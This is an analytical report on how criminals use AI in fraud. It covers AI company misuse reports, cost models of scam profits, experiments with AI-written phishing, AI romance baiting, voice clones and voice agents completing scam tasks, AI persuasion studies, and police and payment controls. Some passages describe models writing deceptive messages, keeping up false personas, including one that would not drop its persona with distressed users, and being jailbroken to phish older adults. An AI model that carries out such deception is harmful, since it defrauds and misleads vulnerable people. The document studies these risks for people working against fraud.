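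In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that AI had made attackers more productive at studying targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Ordinary scams can use much simpler automation. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes criminals posing as police in Asia and the Gulf who register Google accounts in bulk, which does not require an AI agent.

Anthropic found that even in the most automated hacking cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. It describes these as the decisions that matter most to the criminals, who may have kept making them by choice rather than because AI couldn't. None of Anthropic's scam or hacking cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases don't show the limits of current AI.

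### What the companies can see

An AI company can examine only how people use its own models, and criminals often combine several. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Criminals can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them. OpenAI found signs that a Chinese influence operation was doing this, and a scam centre could do the same.

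Scammers can also reach an AI company's models through other firms. C4ADS, working with the Associated Press, interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and examined the code of two sets of tools they used. It found that a network of little-known companies had built leading AI models into these tools. The AI company may then see only requests from a translation service, with the scammers' messages mixed in with thousands of innocent ones.

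Fraud run by people may also be easier to detect than automated fraud, so the reports could overstate how much of the work people still do. Some of the scammers behind the fake dating agency gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. But the instructions for the dating-app personas looked like those for an ordinary AI companion, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges.

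OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them. The estimate depends on how well OpenAI can recognise scammers. A scammer who asks for a translation of a friendly message may look like any other user, so the true ratio could be lower. The estimate also compares numbers of uses rather than amounts of money, and a scammer may need only one successful conversation to take a victim's savings.

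The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of fraud is. But this selection makes the absence of a fully automated fraud from the published cases more informative, because a company that found one would probably consider it notable enough to publish. The absence is moderate evidence that such frauds were rare among the users these companies could identify, and very weak evidence about criminals who run their own models.

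The companies also have an interest in showing that they catch criminals, and an account of an AI carrying out a difficult attack can advertise its abilities. But both have published unflattering details, such as Claude's failure to drop its persona with distressed users.

Outsiders learn little about a scam's income when an AI company bans the scammer's account. The company can see what the scammer typed, but usually not the bank account or cryptocurrency wallet that received the payment. It also can't be sure that the fraud stopped. OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often try to start again after a ban, with some changes to avoid detection. To learn how much AI added to scammers' income, investigators would need to match AI companies' records with payment records.

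### Why fraud could still become more automated

Interpol argues that AI lets criminals "target more victims while making each interaction more convincing", and that high profits will encourage them to use it more. Its prediction doesn't depend on agents already running whole frauds. In Interpol's press release, Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza attributes what he calls "the industrialization of fraud" to AI, cheap digital tools and closer cooperation between criminals.

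The company reports better support the claim about reaching more victims. Anthropic argues that automation reduces an attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so targets that used to bring in too little become worth attacking. Its argument is about hacking, but the same reasoning applies to scams.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one target in 200 pays $2,000, so the average target brings in $10, and that money launderers keep a fifth of the money.

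| | Income per target | Laundering | Conversation | Profit per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker writes the messages | $10 | $2 | $20 | −$12 |
| AI writes the messages | $10 | $2 | $0.50 | $7.50 |
| AI persuades half as many people | $5 | $1 | $0.50 | $3.50 |

A scammer who pays workers loses money on these targets and would leave them alone. AI makes them profitable even if it persuades only half as many people. Fraud could therefore grow a lot even if AI is no better than people at deception. Scam centres that use forced labour would gain less from AI.

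Agents could take over most of the information-handling work in a scam. The reports already show AI profiling victims, inventing personas, writing first messages, keeping up long conversations and recording how much each target might pay. An agent would mainly have to connect these tasks and decide when to move from one to the next. The fake dating agency needed staff for some of those steps, while the dating apps mostly relied on a fixed sequence.

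Reaching victims is harder to automate because scammers need phone numbers, social media accounts or advertisements, and the companies that supply these can cut them off. An agent that writes messages is of little use if a platform blocks the account sending them. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key reason the fake dating agency attracted victims. More generally, it believes that how scammers reach people matters a great deal, however much AI they use.

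Some victims also ask for proof that a text conversation can't provide. The dating-app studio had automated most of its conversations but still paid people to appear on live video. Better live deepfakes could remove much of that work.

Receiving and laundering the money is probably the biggest obstacle. If AI brings in ten times as many payments, criminals need enough bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to receive them, and banks may notice the extra activity. Criminals also have to pay launderers, whose fee becomes a larger share of the scammer's spending as other costs fall. In the example, laundering costs a tenth as much as conversation when a worker writes the messages, but four times as much as conversation when AI writes them.

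Criminals have also begun to automate parts of this. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, pass their identity checks and store the accounts for later. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these accounts received stolen money. The dating-app studio avoided much of the problem by selling users coins through its apps, like an ordinary product, so it didn't have to persuade them to send money to a stranger's account. But it depended on app stores and payment companies, and had to hide part of its payment system whenever the stores reviewed its apps.

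## Experiments on how well AI deceives people

Payment records and company reports describe scams that criminals chose to run, with whatever staff, tools and victims they had. In an experiment, a researcher can randomly assign people to an AI or a human, keep everything else the same and count how many comply. If the groups are large enough, a difference in compliance is an effect of the AI rather than of the kind of scammer who buys it.

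Ethics boards don't let researchers defraud participants of their savings, so these experiments count clicks on a link, app installations or small donations. How useful these counts are for estimating profit depends on how the counted actions contribute to a scam's earnings.

### What an attempt costs and earns

A scammer's expected profit from approaching one person is

p × L − c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, L is the sum taken if it does, and c is the cost of the attempt. Suppose that one attempt in 200 succeeds (p = 0.5%) and that L is $2,764, the average payment Chainalysis recorded across cryptocurrency scams in 2025. The scammer then takes in $13.82 for each person approached. If an attempt costs $10, mostly for a worker's time, the profit is $3.82. If AI cuts the cost to $0.50, the profit is $13.32, about 3.5 times as much, even though the AI is no more persuasive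 than the worker.

The similarity to the 4.5 figure is a coincidence. Chainalysis compared revenue, and in this example the revenue per person approached doesn't change. Cheaper attempts raise revenue only if the scammer makes more of them. A scammer with $10,000 to spend could make 1,000 attempts at $10 each and expect 5 payments, or 20,000 attempts at $0.50 each and expect 100 payments of the same average size. The Chainalysis data roughly fit this pattern, since scams linked to AI sellers received many more payments but not noticeably larger ones.

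A scammer's gain from cheaper attempts depends on how much the target could lose. In the table, the chance of success is always 0.5 per cent.

| Sum taken | Income per attempt | Profit if an attempt costs $10 | Profit if an attempt costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1.50 | −$8.50 | $1.00 |
| $2,764 | $13.82 | $3.82 | $13.32 |
| $50,000 | $250.00 | $240.00 | $249.50 |

At $10 an attempt, a scammer makes a loss on anyone who would lose less than $2,000. At $0.50, that threshold falls to $100, so many people who were too poor to target become worth approaching. When the target could lose $50,000, the same saving adds only 4 per cent to the profit, so the scammer should care much more about persuasion than about cost.

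Scams that are cheaper to attempt can be profitable even if they succeed less often, so experiments need to measure both how AI changes the success rate and how much it cuts the cost of each attempt.

### Phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of AI and human phishing. Spear phishing targets a particular person. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received ordinary spam, one received an email written by a human expert, one received emails written by AI, and one received AI emails that a person had checked.

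For the AI emails, software searched the web for information about each participant, wrote a profile and used it to draft a message. It found accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases, and each email cost about four cents. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person.

| Email | Share who clicked | Human time per email in the profit estimate | Estimated profit per hour |
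|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes | −$4.00 |
| Human expert | 54% | 30 minutes | −$2.00 |
| AI | 54% | 1 minute | $94.80 |
| AI checked by a person | 56% | 4.4 minutes | $36.50 |

The human expert beat the spam by the same margin as the AI, so the low click rate for spam shows the value of a well-aimed message rather than of AI. The expert and the AI tied on click rates of 13 of 24 people and 14 of 26, but with groups that small, the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the emails, because the expert sent the same invitation to everyone in the group, while the AI wrote to each person about their own work.

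The profit estimates in the table use much the same formula as above. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful attack brings in $136, an industry estimate. They also assumed that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payoff, which is the median rate at which legitimate online marketing turns clicks into sales. On these assumptions, an email brings in about $1.73 whether the expert or the AI wrote it. The difference in profit comes entirely from the time the emails take, which the researchers valued at an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

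However, the estimate assumes the expert spends half an hour on each recipient's email, although in the experiment the whole group got the same one. If the half hour is spread over 24 recipients, the expert earns about $77 an hour, not far below the figure for the AI. The researchers reply that a single email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied audience. That is probably true, but the experiment didn't measure how many people would click on the different emails the expert would then have to write.

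According to the paper's abstract, AI can raise the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times for larger audiences. Ratios that large are possible because the expert's estimated profit is close to zero. Under the assumptions most favourable to the expert, 7.9 per cent of clicks pay off and the expert earns $6.10 an hour, compared with $338.60 for AI. Under the middle assumption, the expert loses money, so there is no meaningful ratio.

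The researchers estimate that building the software also costs $16,120. To recover that, a phisher would need to target about 10,200 people under the middle assumption, 2,900 under the most favourable one and 54,000 under the least favourable. Large operations can spread that cost over more targets, which is another reason to expect them to adopt AI first. The researchers acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high, because they leave out the work of turning a click into money.

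The AI emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the journal version of the study published in June 2026, has the same participants and click rates, so it isn't evidence about newer models.

A much larger study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), later tested software that started with only an email address, gathered personal information and wrote a message. In the test on 7,700 people, personalised messages nearly tripled the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to the security company Phishing Tackle. This is better evidence than the 2024 experiment that AI makes personal details cheap to exploit, but it compared personalised messages with generic ones, and a human with the same details might do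 as well.

Click rates vary widely with the audience and the message. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, up to three each. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. That is fewer than one click for every 20 emails, compared with more than one for every two AI emails in the 2024 experiment.

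The study's results do not necessarily mean that older people are harder to fool. The only email printed in full offers free coffee and contains nothing personal except a name, and the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older adults but not whether AI made it work better.

### A week of simulated romance baiting

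In the phishing experiments, AI matched human work at a lower cost. Gressel and colleagues, whose interviews with scam-centre workers appear above, found signs that AI can also be more persuasive than humans. They asked 22 volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed plans adapted from real scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic.

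On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. Forty-six per cent of volunteers installed it when the AI asked, compared with 18 per cent when the human asked. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one described it as a very good listener. They sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that AI could raise a scam's chance of success, but it is fragile. The percentages correspond to ten people and four. The paper doesn't report how many people installed both apps, so we can't tell whether a gap of six could easily be chance. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, so some volunteers may also simply have wanted one app more than the other.

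The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Real scammers have months of practice, and trafficked workers may face violence if they fail. But real scammers often handle dozens of conversations at once, so they may be no more attentive than the employees. The AI's advantage over real scammers could therefore be smaller or larger than in the experiment.

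Participants had to chat every day, which removed one of the hardest parts of a scam, keeping a stranger interested. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would have ignored the AI's first message. It also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are well behind current models. Newer models would probably hold such conversations better.

Insiders told the researchers in interviews that the main barrier to full automation was that trafficked labour still cost less than access to AI models. Weeks of conversation need far more model calls than an email does. If the insiders are right, a scam centre that automated whole relationships would have gained only if the AI persuaded more people or helped it avoid police raids. The interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected AI prices to keep falling.

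After the experiment, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Some had briefly suspected it during the week, then accepted an excuse. People may be fairly good at recognising an AI once they know to look for one, but a scammer's target usually isn't told to look.

### Telling cloned voices from real ones

People get that hint in listening tests but still make many mistakes. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used commercial software to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether both were of the same person. Listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time when one recording was a clone of the other speaker, but the typical listener said yes only 11 per cent of the time when the recordings came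 from two real people with similar voices. The clones therefore captured what makes a voice recognisable, at least to strangers.

Another 300 people heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The software needed only two recorded answers from each speaker, which fits Interpol's claim that cloning takes very little audio, although the researchers don't say how long the answers were.

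The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and longer ones were easier to judge. A parent might notice more than a stranger because they know the voice well, or less because it sounds like their child is in trouble, but the experiment tested neither situation.

The more recent *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online game to collect 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players, who heard clips from 138 voice systems mixed with real speech. Players recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 per cent in a 2021 version of the game. They correctly identified 64.1 per cent of the real voices, down from 72.7 per cent in 2021.

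Müller and Choong conclude that people haven't become worse at hearing fakes but have started to distrust real speech. Their numbers suggest that both have happened. Players called about 36 per cent of the real clips fake, up from 27 per cent. People who answer "fake" more often should catch more fakes for that reason alone, yet these players caught slightly fewer. Real and fake voices had therefore become harder to tell apart. (The 2026 game also used different recordings, which could explain part of the change.)

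The overall figure includes many older systems whose fakes are easy to spot. Players caught only 61.3 per cent of fakes from commercial services, very close to what Barrington and colleagues found. An automatic detector was right about 94.5 per cent of the time, but such detectors often do worse on systems that are new to them.

Unlike these two experiments, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the words of a scam. The researchers played 16 clips of fake bank, tax and prize calls to 22 people. The listeners correctly told AI voices from human ones only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The clips used just two AI voices and two human ones, so the result may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general.

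The decision to pay also depends on more than recognising a voice. Someone can refuse a perfect clone of their grandson's voice because he is in the next room, or send money to a stranger without caring whether the voice is synthetic. These experiments show that a clone can often pass as the real person, but they don't measure how much that adds to a scammer's income.

### Voice agents that attempt scams

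Two experiments from 2024 tested AI that could hold a telephone conversation by itself. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a vishing (voice phishing) system that tried to get people to disclose sensitive information. It succeeded with 77 per cent of participants who had received no warning about disclosing it, but with only 33 per cent of those who were well informed about the risks.

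The researchers estimated that a call would cost an attacker about $0.39. At those success rates, each success would cost $0.50 to $1.20. The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI was more persuasive than a person. Knowing about the risks made a bigger difference in this test than AI made in either of the direct comparisons with humans described above.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent built on GPT-4o could carry out the practical steps of a scam, such as logging in to an account and moving money. The researchers ran each of five scams five times on real websites.

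| Task | Successes in five attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Steal Gmail login details | 3 | $0.28 |
| Steal Instagram login details | 2 | $0.19 |
| Transfer cryptocurrency | 2 | $0.12 |
| Obtain a gift card while posing as a tax official | 1 | $0.17 |
| Transfer money from a bank account | 1 | $2.51 |

The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts, or 36 per cent. The researchers played the victims and acted as if they believed the agent, so the results don't measure how persuasive it was. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard a username or password. The bank transfer was the hardest task, taking 26 actions in about three minutes.

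The reported costs leave out failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each successful bank transfer would cost a thief about $12.50. That is still tiny compared with what the thief could take from a bank account, provided real victims cooperate as readily as the researchers did.

Newer models understand speech and operate websites much more reliably, so 36 per cent is probably far too low for the same tasks today. Fang and colleagues expected this and called their result a lower bound. But a scammer still has to convince the victim, and these two experiments tested persuasion and technical steps separately. To test a complete scam, one agent would have to do both with people who weren't expecting it.

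### Raising real donations

Most of these experiments stop before anyone pays. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much money people gave, although to a real charity. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with an AI fundraiser, a professional canvasser or an AI that discussed something unrelated.

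The 18 canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the unrelated conversation, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could have been from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of roughly 15 pence is far too large to be chance.

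The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. The second effect was the larger one.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from fitting more factual claims into each conversation. In related experiments on political opinions, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

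A scammer posing as a lonely engineer would raise suspicion by sending 300-word replies within a second. The AI in the romance-baiting experiment wrote short messages with delays and typos. If it really was more persuasive than the humans, the reason must have been something other than long, instant replies, perhaps its constant attention. Long, detailed answers would suit a fake investment adviser or customer-service chat much better.

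More worryingly, inaccurate claims in the political experiments were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A fraudster who invents facts may therefore be almost as persuasive as an honest advocate, at least until the target checks the claims.

Even so, honest persuasion is only indirect evidence about fraud. Save the Children is a real, well-known charity, and the donors were giving away a bonus they had only just received. They didn't have to trust a stranger with their savings, hide the payment from relatives or ignore a bank's warning. The canvassers may also be more persuasive in person than in writing, whereas many scammers do their work in writing.

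The effect on donations didn't last either. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect from the AI or the canvassers. That would hardly matter to a scammer who needs one quick payment, but it would matter more in romance baiting, where the victim has to keep believing for months. However, the scammer would also keep talking to them during that time.

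### From a click to a stolen payment

The chance of success in the cost model depends on several steps, and most of these experiments measure only one of them. If, again using invented numbers, 10 per cent of targets respond, 10 per cent of those try to pay, and half of the payments get past the bank, the chance of success is the product of the three, which is the 0.5 per cent used earlier.

If AI doubles the share of people who respond to a scam, the scammer's income doubles only if the additional people are just as likely to pay. They might click out of curiosity and leave when they see a request for money, which would add nothing to income. A study that ends with the click doesn't measure how many people would pay, so Heiding and colleagues had to use a conversion rate from ordinary marketing.

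Ethical limits prevent researchers from threatening people, exploiting a recent bereavement or spending six months isolating someone from their family, so experiments may underestimate what a determined scammer can achieve, with or without AI. But they may also overestimate it, because the volunteers have agreed to take part and sometimes have to keep the conversation going. Requests to install a free app or give away part of a £1 bonus are also much easier to accept than a request for $20,000.

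Longer contact gives a scammer more time to build trust, but it also gives the victim more chances to talk to a friend, search for the investment company's name or notice a contradiction. The longest contact in any of these experiments was seven days of chat, and the volunteers had no money at risk to give them a reason to check.

The five test transfers by Fang and colleagues were the only part of these experiments in which a bank could have stopped the scam. In real scams, a bank's intervention can determine whether the victim loses any money. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on a link in Heiding and Lermen's study told them he had recently come close to losing money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

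## What police operations and payment controls have achieved

A bank can still stop a scam after the scammer has persuaded the victim to pay. Many of the recommendations in Interpol's March 2026 assessment would give banks and police more chances to do that. Interpol wants countries to freeze stolen money quickly, monitor transactions as they happen and supervise cryptocurrency companies more closely. It also wants banks, technology companies, telecoms operators and police to share information routinely, because each has different information about a fraud. A bank can see that several customers have paid the same new account, for example, but it can't see that one number has called thousands of people, as a telecoms operator can.

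Few of the recommendations concern AI. Interpol asks governments to make it a crime to use generative AI maliciously for impersonation and voice cloning, and to train investigators to recognise AI-generated material. Fraud is already illegal, so a new offence would matter mainly when nobody has lost money yet, or against people who knowingly sell cloning tools to criminals. Many of those sellers work on Telegram, and the victims' police often cannot reach them. Lawmakers would also have to define "maliciously" narrowly enough to exclude dubbing and satire.

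Alongside the assessment, Interpol launched guidelines for national anti-scam centres, which summarise methods that have worked for police in different countries. At the same time, it launched Operation Shadow Storm, the British-funded task force on scam centres, which will focus on Southeast Asia at first. According to the UK government, investigators will pool what they know about scammers' bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, phone numbers and social media profiles, then freeze accounts, cut off communications and carry out raids together. Interpol appears to have published no results from Shadow Storm by early December 2026.

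At the Vienna summit, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and six other companies signed a voluntary accord on preventing and detecting scams, according to the Wilson Center. No bank or telecoms operator signed it.

### How I-GRIP works

Interpol's main tool for stopping payments is called Global Rapid Intervention of Payments, or I-GRIP. It is a fast channel for requests between police forces, and Interpol itself can't freeze an account. A request goes through four steps:

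1. The victim reports the fraud to local police, with details of the payment.
2. Those police send a request through Interpol to the country that received the money.
3. Authorities there trace the account and have the money withheld under their own law.
4. They confirm what they have stopped, look for the rest, and begin the separate process of returning it.

In the Timor-Leste case described earlier, a company in Singapore discovered the fraud four days after paying. Interpol's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024) gives both 24 and 25 July as the date when Singapore learned that most of the money was safe, so the second and third steps took a day or two. These steps worked because the criminals had left $39 million of the $42.3 million in the account. If the criminals had moved it on the first day, the same quick response would have found very little.

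Interpol launched the I-GRIP system in 2022 after testing an early version during an operation called HAECHI-II, according to Interpol's *Financial crime initiatives*. By 2023 countries had used it to intercept more than $200 million, Interpol reported. They made more than 1,000 requests a year in 2024 and 2025, but the assessment doesn't give the number that stopped a payment. There were far fewer requests than the roughly one million complaints the FBI alone received in 2025, although many of those complaints would not have involved a foreign transfer that anyone could still stop.

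The number may be low partly because police don't know the system exists. Finextra's *Sibos*, a report from a banking conference, reports that Interpol officer Sungyong Kang urged member countries to tell their local police about I-GRIP, since local officers have to make the requests. Kang also said that many countries struggle to work out whom to contact when they receive a request, and suggested that banks set up a general account to receive requests.

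The receiving country also needs a legal power to hold the money. The Government of Gibraltar's *GFIU and Gibraltar INTERPOL Sub-Bureau join forces to combat financial crime* describes how the territory's financial intelligence unit combines I-GRIP with its own power to suspend suspicious transactions. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to stop because they often don't pass through a bank, according to Dark Reading's *Interpol Leverages Global System to Curtail Fraud Payments* (2026).

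Freezing accounts quickly can also harm innocent people. Stolen money often passes through the accounts of people who don't know where it came from, such as a shopkeeper whose customer is a criminal. Lokmat Times reports that people in India whose accounts police have frozen in fraud investigations can complain to the police station, then appeal to district and state officers. This appeals process suggests that wrongful freezes are common enough to need one, though it doesn't show how common. Interpol reports how many accounts were blocked in its operations but not how many were later released, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

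### Arrests and recovered money

Interpol also coordinates operations in which many countries pursue fraud during the same few months. The table combines figures from the assessment with those in Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) and *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026). The Serengeti operations covered ransomware as well as fraud.

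| Operation | Dates | Countries and territories | Arrests | Money intercepted, seized or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Light 2024 | March to May 2024 | 61 | Nearly 4,000 | $257 million |
| HAECHI VI | April to August 2025 | 40 | 32,835 | $439 million |
| Serengeti 2.0 | June to August 2025 | 19 | 1,209 | $97.4 million |
| Red Card 2.0 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 16 | 651 | Not given |
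| First Light 2026 | January to April 2026 | 97 | 5,811 | $293 million |
| Serengeti III | June to August 2026 | 21 | 1,462 | Over $105 million |

HAECHI VI recovered the most, but its $439 million is about 0.1 per cent of the $442 billion that the Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimates people lose in a year. The comparison is rough because the operation lasted five months and covered some crimes that the survey left out, and its total excludes what police recover in their ordinary work. But even if total recoveries were ten times as large, criminals would have kept about 99 per cent of the money. The share recovered from illegal trade of all kinds is also low. Jürgen Stock, then Interpol's Secretary General, said that authorities trace and return only 2 to 3 per cent of that money, according to The Free Press Journal's *Interpol says only 2-3% recovered from $2-3 trillion annual illegal trade*.

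Recoveries look much better when police compare them with losses in their own cases. Investigators in Serengeti III recovered about 27 per cent of the more than $385 million in losses that they linked to the criminals. That percentage excludes losses from frauds that nobody reported or investigated.

The totals also depend on which countries take part. First Light intercepted 14 per cent more money in 2026 than in 2024, but 36 more countries and territories took part, so the average for each fell from about $4.2 million to $3 million. HAECHI VI led to about 820 arrests per country, compared with about 60 for First Light 2026, probably because a few countries made most of the HAECHI arrests or because countries count arrests differently.

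Governments that pay for an operation may influence which crimes it pursues. South Korea supports HAECHI, and China paid for First Light 2026, according to *Chinese-Funded Interpol Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 5,800 Arrests* (Poireault, 2026). This possible influence is another reason not to treat changes in results between operations as changes in fraud, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

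Arrests can rise while fraud is growing, because police have more cases to work on. In First Light 2026, police analysed 152,808 cases and solved about 23,700, or 15.5 per cent, according to Yusof's *Singapore agencies join INTERPOL anti-fraud operation* (2026). The people arrested may also be easy to replace. Interpol says police regularly shut down scam centres, but the leaders remain hard to identify because they work through intermediaries and shell companies. In a 2026 operation against West African crime groups, police identified 263 suspects and made 58 arrests, according to Interpol's *58 arrests in global effort to dismantle West African organized crime groups* (2026).

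The largest action against scam centres that Interpol describes took place in Myanmar between February and December 2025. China, Myanmar and Thailand demolished 635 buildings in the KK Park compound, emptied another compound, Yatai New City, and detained 14,000 foreigners from 54 countries. If scam centres hold "hundreds of thousands" of people worldwide, as Interpol says, the detainees were at most 7 per cent of them. Interpol concludes that the centres continue to grow "more dangerous, sophisticated and widespread" despite intensified police work.

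Blockchain companies could measure the effect of the Myanmar raids with the kind of before-and-after comparison described earlier. They would also need to check whether the same scammers were using new wallets, because otherwise the raids would seem to have succeeded even if the scammers had only moved across the border.

Interpol's General Assembly opened in Hong Kong on 30 November, according to Interpol (2026). Member countries endorsed a resolution on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism and voted unanimously to make the Silver Notice permanent, according to a Hong Kong press release republished as LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). Police had issued more than 300 Silver Notices and Diffusions since January 2025 to trace assets worth $2.5 billion, but the release doesn't give the amount recovered.

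### Falling losses in Singapore

National loss figures are a better test of whether controls reduce fraud, because they include cases that police didn't pursue. Singapore's scam losses fell from S$1.11 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025 (the $721 million that Interpol cites), while AI tools were becoming cheaper and better. Malay Mail (2026) reports a 19 per cent fall, but its own figures give about 18 per cent, close to the 17.9 per cent in The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026).

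The number of scam cases fell more, from 51,501 to 37,308, so the average loss rose from about S$21,600 to S$24,500.

Cases in Singapore fell by another 14.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 16,821, and losses fell by 17.9 per cent, to S$410.6 million, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). However, police often raise their loss figures later. The loss total for the first half of 2024 grew by more than a third after police reclassified cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025).

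| First half of | Losses as first published | Losses as given a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | S$385.6 million | S$522.4 million |
| 2025 | S$456.4 million | S$500.2 million |
| 2026 | S$410.6 million | Not yet known |

The 17.9 per cent fall in losses compares a new figure for 2026 with a revised one for 2025. If police raise the new figure by about 10 per cent, as they did last year's, the fall will shrink to 10 per cent. If they raise it by the same proportion as they raised the 2024 figure, losses will turn out to have risen by 11 per cent. The fall in the number of cases is more reliable, since police barely revised the count for the first half of 2025, from 19,665 to 19,644.

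A few very large cases can also distort the annual totals. The Timor-Leste email led one company to send about S$57 million in July 2024. If police counted the whole payment as a loss, removing it from the 2024 total reduces the 2025 fall in losses from 18 to 13 per cent. This case may also explain much of the significant fall in business email compromise losses in 2025.

Even after these corrections, Singapore's case numbers have clearly departed from their earlier trend. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025), scam and cybercrime cases in the first half of the year rose from 8,977 in 2021 to 28,625 in 2024, then fell to 22,476 in 2025. First-half cases grew by 61 per cent in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, by 68 per cent in 2023 and by 17.5 per cent in 2024. Growth therefore slowed, and cases then fell, in the years when generative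 AI became widely available.

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* credits partnerships and enforcement for the latest fall. Its examples are orders requiring Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation, a "facility restriction framework", and improvements to a system that finds and disrupts scams. Because police introduced or expanded several measures while cases were falling, it is hard to tell which of them worked. Cases were already down by about a fifth in the first half of 2025, so measures that began later can't have started the decline.

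Other explanations are possible. The raids in Myanmar may have disrupted groups that targeted Singaporeans. People may have grown more suspicious after years of warnings, or scammers may have moved to countries where payments are easier to collect. In that last case, Singapore's controls would have worked for Singapore without reducing fraud worldwide.

Some kinds of scam grew while the total fell. Cases in which criminals posed as government officials rose by 123.6 per cent in 2025. Criminals could use cloned voices and faces in such scams, but they can also run them without AI, and the count doesn't show how many cases involved it. In the first half of 2026, e-commerce scams rose by 19.3 per cent to 3,865 cases, according to Marketing-Interactive's *eCommerce scams surge in SG* (2026). They made up almost a quarter of all scam cases but only 2 per cent of the losses, so a control that prevented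 all of them would barely reduce total losses.

Researchers could estimate what the controls achieved by comparing scams that a new rule affects with scams that it doesn't. If impersonation through Apple's and Google's messaging services fell sharply after the government's order while impersonation by telephone stayed the same, the order would be the likely cause. If both fell equally, something else was probably responsible. Researchers would also have to check whether scammers had switched from messages to calls.

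### Rising losses in the United Kingdom

British losses moved in the opposite direction, rising by 4 per cent in 2025 according to UK Finance. Interpol quotes a much larger increase from the City of London Police, 33 per cent to about $3.5 billion, in an assessment covering 2024 and 2025. The police total is about twice the UK Finance one and covers a different period, so the size of the increase depends a good deal on the source.

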